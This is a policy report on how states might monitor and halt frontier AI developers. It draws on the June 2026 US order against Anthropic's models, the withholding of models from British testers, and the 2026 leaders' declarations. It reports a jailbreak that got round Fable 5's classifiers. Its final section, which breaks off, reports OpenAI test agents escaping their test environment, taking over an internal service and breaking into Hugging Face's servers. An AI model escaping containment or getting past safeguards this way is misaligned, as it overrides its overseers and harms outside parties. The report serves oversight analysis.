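# Coordinating enforcement across many AI developers and states under a shared oversight body

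## The task of a shared oversight body and what exists in December 2026

A shared oversight body for AI would be an institution that several states set up to monitor AI developers in all those states, and to request or order action when a system looks dangerous. No such body exists as of December 2026. Governments can regulate, and sometimes stop, the companies on their own territory, but no international organisation can inspect a developer, restrict a model or switch one off. The idea gained support in the second half of 2026, after AI systems under test at several companies broke into outsiders' computers. More than 20 political leaders and the Secretary-General of the United Nations have since asked for some form of international oversight. The government of the United States, where many of the leading developers are based, opposes international regulation.

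### How a model comes into being and who can reach it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. It starts as a huge collection of random numbers that together turn an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. During training, which takes weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process a vast store of text and other data. After each batch of guesses, a program measures the error and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developer, meaning the company or state agency that trains the model, then trains it further on human ratings and on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems. The resulting model can follow instructions and work as an agent, which means that it uses software tools and carries out a long series of steps without a person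 directing each one.

The finished numbers, called the model's weights, fit on a few storage drives, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running one copy takes far less computing power than training did, so a developer can run thousands of copies at once on the hardware it used for training. The difference between training a model and copying it matters for enforcement because someone can carry the weights across a border in a suitcase, while a training run needs a large building full of scarce chips and a great deal of electricity.

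The computers often belong to someone other than the developer, typically a cloud company. Whoever runs them is the host. The developer's home state can fine the company, search its offices or take its managers to court. A state that only has users can ban the service or penalise a local subsidiary, but it cannot control a training run abroad. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that a system built in one country, hosted in another and used worldwide meets different rules in each. A model can also affect a state that did not choose to use it. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an agent of the US company OpenAI had got into nonpublic files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. A government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal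 data.

### What there is to monitor, and what there is to stop

A shared body could have three different jobs. Monitoring means finding out what developers are training, what their models can do and what has gone wrong, through reports, tests, records of chip use or examiners who work inside the company. Intervening short of a halt means changing a developer's conduct while the system stays on, for example by requiring extra tests before release, limiting who may use a model or delaying the next training run. Halting means issuing a halt order, a binding instruction to stop a training run, switch off a running system or withdraw a model. States may well let a body monitor developers without giving it the power to issue halt orders.

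How hard a halt is depends on what has to stop, and on how many machines somebody would have to reach.

| Target | Where it sits | A step short of a halt | What a halt would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | One large data centre, or a few | Pause for tests; cap the computing power | The host ends the job and the developer locks away the saved weights |
| A model used only inside a company | The developer's own or rented servers | Cut its internet access; limit which staff and tools it works with | The developer shuts down every running copy and seals the weights |
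| A public service | Servers, often in several states | Block certain functions, customers or countries | The developer and its hosts withdraw the model from all users |
| Agents acting on outsiders' computers | The developer's servers and every machine the agents have entered | Revoke passwords and network access | The developer stops the agents, and owners clean the affected machines |
| Published weights | Any computer to which someone has downloaded them | Ask websites to take the files down | No complete halt is possible |

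In principle, a training run is the simplest case, because the host can end it with a command. But developers save the weights at intervals in case hardware fails, and a stopped run can restart from the last saved copy. An order to stop a run therefore has to cover the saved copies too, and somebody has to keep monitoring the chips.

A model that only the developer's staff use is harder to find out about, because outsiders have no product to examine. The 2026 break-ins that Biometric Update lists, including the one in July at Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, all happened during testing, before the systems had reached customers. A body that looked only at released products would have missed them.

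A developer can readily shut off a public AI service, but limiting the shutdown to particular users is difficult. In June 2026 a US order barred foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. If AI agents are working on outsiders' computers, stopping them at the developer's end does not remove stolen passwords or planted programs from machines in other states. The machines' owners or the local police have to deal with those.

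Nobody can recall model weights once they have been published or stolen. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from US companies. A government can still press the big hosts not to run such a model, which would limit how many copies run at once. But the files would still exist, which is a strong reason to act before release or not to count on acting at all.

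Whatever the target, four questions decide whether an order would have any effect:

1. Who may give it?
2. Who carries it out?
3. With what people and equipment?
4. What follows if the developer, or its home state, refuses?

The authority to order a halt, the technical ability to carry it out and the power to compel compliance can easily belong to different bodies. A council of ministers might have the authority but no engineers who know which machines to turn off. A cloud company has the engineers, but usually no right to inspect what its customer is training. If a company refuses to comply, its home state can send in the courts or the police, but if that state also refuses, other states have only trade measures, sanctions and, in the extreme, force.

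### What international law offers

A treaty binds the states that join it but does not by itself bind companies. If a group of states agreed to cap training runs, each would still have to pass a law giving its officials the power to enter a data centre or fine a developer. A developer in a state outside the treaty would have no obligations under it.

The UN Security Council is the one body that can compel states to follow a particular measure they have not agreed to. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare a threat to international peace, oblige all UN members to apply sanctions, and authorise military force. In 2004 it used this power in Resolution 1540 to require every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. In principle it could do something similar for AI, but such a decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no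 vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, could therefore each veto an order to halt one of their own developers.

A new body founded by treaty could do without the veto, though only because states would be free to stay out.

The UN's existing AI bodies have no power to order anything. The General Assembly set up two of them in August 2025: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped to create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that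 states can review them only in 2027 or 2028, when they might give them "more teeth". Nighat Dad, who has sat on the Scientific Panel, said that "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and with the few governments that host them.

### The declarations of autumn 2026

The "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" comes closest to a request for a shared oversight body. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it on 21 September. Twenty-two leaders back it, according to Hindustan Times (2026), including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore, the president of South Africa, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. They want developers to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to agree on common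 standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification (checking that everyone does what they agreed to) and bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

An institution with those functions could monitor but not halt anything, and the leaders left the thresholds to later negotiation. The absence of major states is also a serious weakness. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, names the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India as missing. Four of these hold a veto in the Security Council, out of five states that do.

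In a separate French initiative, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November, in person and by video, for the "Paris Call" on AI safety. The leaders of Japan, Canada and the UK took part, as did the US Treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories want a common framework for evaluating models, including for loss of control, and early warning of serious incidents. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. Developers commit to disclosing known risks, giving qualified outside evaluators access and setting up ways to interrupt their systems.

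This last promise bears more directly on a halt than anything else in the autumn's declarations, but it lets the developer decide whether to halt. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. Neither the US nor China signed, according to The Next Web's November report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

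At a summit in Bridgetown on 23 November that the UN and Barbados co-hosted, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to establish a multilateral framework for AI risks by next year, with independent and credible oversight, The Brussels Times reports. According to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, he spoke of comparable assessments, common terminology, shared lessons from incidents and help for countries that want to test AI systems themselves. He did not ask for uniform rules. The General Assembly will next discuss the subject in an informal meeting on 15 December.

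The US government's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Donald Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. The six came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders were at the meeting and did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* records. The Accord has four layers:

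- technical controls on the models, including against unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord is voluntary. According to Kumari, in *US AI accord*, Trump called it "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility that its measures may one day become law. It has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. Basu (2026) summed up the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

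After a meeting with the companies on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the Accord. By the end of the month the companies are to hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These details come from a White House statement that the Russian state agency Sputnik quotes in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also reportedly plan their own standards authority. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under a federal agency's supervision. Both arrangements are American, and neither gives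 foreign governments a say.

### Amodei's two essays and the power to block training

Some of the pressure for outside control comes from the industry. In July, employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. They wrote that the world still "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague.

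Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay of 12 September. He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could have been catastrophic had they been more capable. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps. Developers would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. He uses "pacing" to mean that developers take enough time to make a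 model safe and outsiders confirm they have done so, rather than that development halts.

On 30 November Amodei followed this with an outline for US legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five elements, which *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes in more detail. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

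The blocking power matters most for a halt. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column otherwise hostile to the plan, it would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release, subject to a defined administrative process. The US government could therefore order a halt, even for models that nobody outside the company can see. The proposal would do nothing about developers in other countries.

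Critics attack the plan from opposite sides. Hot Air describes it as a scheme to hand control of the whole industry to evaluators who have funding from or personal ties to Anthropic's circle. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw AI that humans cannot control, thinks slowing down is not enough. Amodei answers such demands by calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that careful developers can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the list but doubts that it would change much: the major labs already test their models, and a company that wanted to game a risk report probably could. He also says that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that the companies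 promised. That objection seems the strongest, because a government cannot sensibly use a blocking power if it learns about a dangerous model only from the developer's own reports.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes that most laws need. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin thinks would be hard to get at today's level of concern.

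### What the governments want

Trump's main argument is the race with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said on 13 September, when he played down calls for a slowdown. He has also dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence as a "hoax". According to the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, quoted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), his administration opposes international regulation because it believes this would hold back innovation. It accepts state intervention but wants the United States to make the decisions. Fortune reported in July that the administration had spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models, with few rules and little transparency.

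The race argument is strong against a slowdown that binds only American companies, but much weaker against an agreement that also binds China, provided each side could check the other's compliance. Much therefore depends on whether verification is feasible and whether Beijing would agree to it.

Amodei's September essay called both for cooperation with China and for continued limits on selling it advanced chips. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Neither reply rejects international oversight, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, but the two sides disagree over the chip limits. In the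 Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the Chinese side is asking what cooperation on safety would look like while the US restricts China's access to computing power. The two governments have still taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The EU is the largest power that openly backs a new institution. In her annual speech on 16 September, von der Leyen argued that if developers want to slow down, governments should be no less clear. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that she supported a "pause", but she said "slow down" and "pace the frontier". She promised to work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI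 should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Virkkunen has since pledged to keep seeking an international agreement despite US resistance. She argues that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on.

Britain did not sign the September Call and wants to broker its own agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts can check on them, and AI serves the public good. "Step in" might one day cover a halt, though Burnham has not proposed who would order it. The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and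 28 November 2027, almost a year after the committee hearing, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. On 4 December, King Charles III and technology executives presented a separate set of British guidelines for "responsible development", as Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026) reports.

Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for now that Washington and Beijing will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Trager (2026) proposes an international standards body instead. As the Bulgarian outlet Actualno explains in *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, states would write the body's safety standards into their own laws,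 the body would certify the states that comply, and members would favour AI trade with certified states. No international inspectors would enter any company. His precedents include the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. It puts states with weak rules on grey and black lists so that banks stop doing business there, and about 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards.

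Trager thinks states could set up such a body within months, and unlike the autumn's declarations, it would penalize states for refusing. But because the penalty falls on states and works through markets, it would do little to stop a particular training run or a group of agents already at large. To stop those, the body would depend on national regulators with the power and staff to act quickly.

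## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter telling it to get a licence before letting foreigners use its two newest models. By that night the company had switched both models off for every user in the world. The licence requirement had the effect of a halt order, and the US government needed no other state's agreement to impose it. Three months later the same government used its power over American developers to keep unreleased models from British testers.

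### The release and the letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic rates that model above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, which uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (the British state's testing agency) and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test these safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to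 foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required the company "until further notice" to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including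 Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. According to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*, Amazon's cloud unit, which also hosted the models, said late that evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". At 10:29 pm, about five hours after the letter arrived, ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported that both models were down.

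### Eighteen days of talks

Company staff and officials met almost daily from then on. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the restrictions. On Monday, senior Anthropic engineers went to the Commerce Department to negotiate, joined by the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Among other things, they asked what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement and who would decide, which nobody outside the government knew.

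Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

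By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses more harmless programming requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments.

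### How a limited order became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's letter allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to identify them in real time. Blocking whole countries by internet address would not have been enough, because under the export rules anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident counts as foreign, wherever they are, and so do organisations incorporated abroad.

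Business customers made the sorting even harder. Many of them use a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, so the person behind a request may never log in to Anthropic. The National Law Review warned companies that a sales platform or coding tool could be passing foreign employees' prompts to Fable 5 without anyone having decided to allow it. In that case, Anthropic sees only an American company's account.

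More notice would have helped, as would a list of countries instead of a rule about individuals. But even with several months to prepare, the company would have had to ask for proof of citizenship from what it says are hundreds of millions of users. Dean Ball, a former White House official, told users to expect such requests. A narrower order may look more proportionate but still be impossible to carry out, so whoever drafts a halt order should define its target by something the developer or host can already see in its own systems, such as a model, a data centre or a customer account.

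### What it cost, and whom Washington asked

Companies whose products used Fable 5 lost access to it without warning. They could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available, but some first had to check whether their contracts and internal validation rules allowed it. One customer, the US legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued the federal government on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported.

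The loss of Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with the order's purpose. Glasswing partners were using it to find vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers did, and they lost access too. Axios writes that the removal stunted the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

The US government does not appear to have consulted those allies. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). He told a House committee in July that the letter had also gone through no interagency review and that the rules required none, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but a letter of this type does not need their formal sign-off. The State Department, which handles relations with allies, therefore had no guaranteed part in a decision to cut them off. Some European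 lawmakers responded by calling the American power a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to build up its own AI.

### The legal basis

US export law lets the Commerce Department require licences for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can privately inform a single company that a certain kind of transaction now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it publishes a general rule. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as the June 2026 order.

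Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, among them China, Russia and Venezuela. For these two provisions to support the order, four things had to be true:

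1. Export law covers an AI model as such.
2. Letting a person use a model counts as exporting it, or as "releasing" technology to that person.
3. The two models posed an unacceptable risk of use by hostile military intelligence.
4. That risk justified a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

Lawyers most doubted the claim about access. When someone in Paris sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only the answer is sent back. Inside the United States, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but the rule requires a release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The law firm Mayer Brown,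 writing on Mondaq, adds that BIS told companies in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

The government's best reply is that a rival can use distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review answers by analogy that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much labour, reconstruct the source code from it. This is persuasive as a reading of the existing rules, but the policy concern remains because distillation can carry some of a model's ability across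 a border.

The other steps had their own weaknesses. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration dropped, would have controlled model weights, not models. The military-intelligence provision concerns named countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for extending it to everyone in the world. The firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking ability gave the worry about foreign spies a factual basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised another theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it helped someone develop a controlled item. But in his letter, Lutnick named the models and did not mention particular answers.

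None of this slowed the shutdown. Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting, obeyed the order and negotiated. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the order Legion wanted the judge to strike down was no longer in force. A company that faces criminal penalties if it defies an order and a few weeks' lost service if it obeys has good reason to comply first, even if it thinks the order is unlawful.

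### The dispute over evidence and procedure

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials also thought Anthropic had not taken Amazon's findings seriously. Amodei tried in three phone calls to convince them that the bypass was not a real jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. The article also quotes David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, accusing the company of putting its consumer product before safety. A congresswoman asked Kessler about a report that Amazon's chief executive had alerted the White House, but he would not confirm it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter. He said the government had evaluated the risk and that this was the task of the Center for AI Standards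 and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit.

Anthropic responded to the evidence by arguing that the bypass had exposed nothing special. The company ran the same tasks on older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer. If a Chinese model could already do this, Chinese intelligence had little to gain from the bypass in the report. Anthropic also writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That fits poorly with Kessler's account, because it means the unit responsible for judging the risk thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly failed.

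The government may still have had good reason for concern. Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and they cover only one technique. The company has said that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock all of a model's dangerous abilities. Officials who had just learned of one weakness might reasonably have feared others. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was.

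Anthropic's complaint about procedure was much stronger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter without specifics and evidence that officials gave only by word of mouth. The company had called for a government power to block releases two days earlier, and it repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bullock made a similar criticism from outside the company. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) left open whether the decision was wise but objected that officials had improvised it from powers meant for other things, with no due process for the developer.

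Anthropic and officials disagreed partly because developers and governments had no common scale for how bad a jailbreak is, so one side could see a trivial bug and the other an emergency in the same report. Anthropic has since proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared oversight body would need a similar scale before its first order, or several governments would have the same argument over each order.

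The order also raised doubts about the government's motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Nobody has shown that it was, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when the government gives no public reasons and is both the developer's regulator and its opponent in court.

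### From orders to requests

The government also sought to restrict an OpenAI model that month, but did so without a letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC reported later that summer that OpenAI and Anthropic now needed explicit government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official said participation was voluntary.

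An executive order of 2 June had set up a legally voluntary framework under which developers may show the government new models up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. After June, developers who received even a polite request from Washington would remember what had happened to Fable 5.

### The British testers

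The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-funded state body that tests frontier models, but it has no legal right to access them. Developers give it access before release under voluntary agreements. For a time, it worked with its US counterpart, CAISI. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, described the two institutes' joint search for security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems.

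On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had left the British out of its pre-release testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. The US government wanted time to secure American systems first. A senior US official told Politico that it made the request because "they're American companies and this has been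 our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

The institute kept some access to models. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. The timing was still damaging, because the news broke the week Prime Minister Burnham was at the UN offering the institute for a leading role in global AI safety. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

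Like the request, the reversal was made quietly. According to CNA, the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give the British early access. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced it in a speech the next day. By then the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. When Bloomberg asked Narayan whether the change would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", NDTV Profit reported.

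### What this means for a foreign or joint evaluator

A request from one White House office could interrupt the work of Britain's respected institute, even though Britain is a close US ally. Britain had no treaty or contract to invoke. A joint body of many states, some of them on worse terms with Washington, should expect its access to be no more secure unless that access rests on more than goodwill.

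Its staff would also be a difficulty. Under the June letter, a Norwegian examiner working in Anthropic's San Francisco office would be a foreign person, and the company would have needed a licence to show them the model. A body founded outside the United States might count as foreign even if it sent only Americans. This is an inference from the definitions in the export rules, and a court might reject the order's whole theory of access. But an embedded evaluator does more than type questions. If the job includes handling the weights, the case for calling that a release of technology is much stronger, as even Harvard Law Review accepts for Anthropic's own employees.

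The home state has good reason to limit early access to a model that is good at hacking. Each extra group with access could leak it, and a government may sensibly want to repair its own systems before others see what the model can do. A short delay would do little harm, but an open-ended one would mean that foreign testers see a model only after the home state has decided what they may see, perhaps when it is already in use. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so excluding them will probably do more harm over time.

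The exemption of 26 June suggests a way round part of this problem. Lutnick exempted certain listed organisations and all their foreign employees from the licence requirement. A treaty could require each home state to put the shared body on a similar standing list, set a maximum number of days for any national review, and forbid the state to remove the body without notice. Lutnick's list had none of those protections, and Congress would have to write them into US law because a later commerce secretary could otherwise undo them with another letter.

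The US government was able to halt the service in an evening because one American company held the weights, ran the service on computers whose owners would do as it asked, and chose to obey. The order did not test harder kinds of enforcement. Anthropic kept the weights, the letter did not stop it from training more models, and the same letter to a developer in Beijing would have achieved nothing. A shared body that wanted to stop a service run from the United States would do best to ask the US government, which can act faster than any council of states. If that government refused, the body would have to rely on states that cannot reach the servers, and it might never have seen the model.

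## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository. Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. A week later, OpenAI worked out that they were its own. During the intrusion, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know they had attacked anyone. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which company to ask to stop them, whereas in June the US government had known where to send its order.

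According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 700 agents took part in the break-in. Most ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. They reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, which were apparently related to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it distributes.

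### Who knew what, and when

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event | Who knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI | 46 days before the intrusion |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders | 14 days before |
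| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service and switch it off; hacking tests resume on 7 July | OpenAI's responders | 6 days before |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's report shows | 3 days before |
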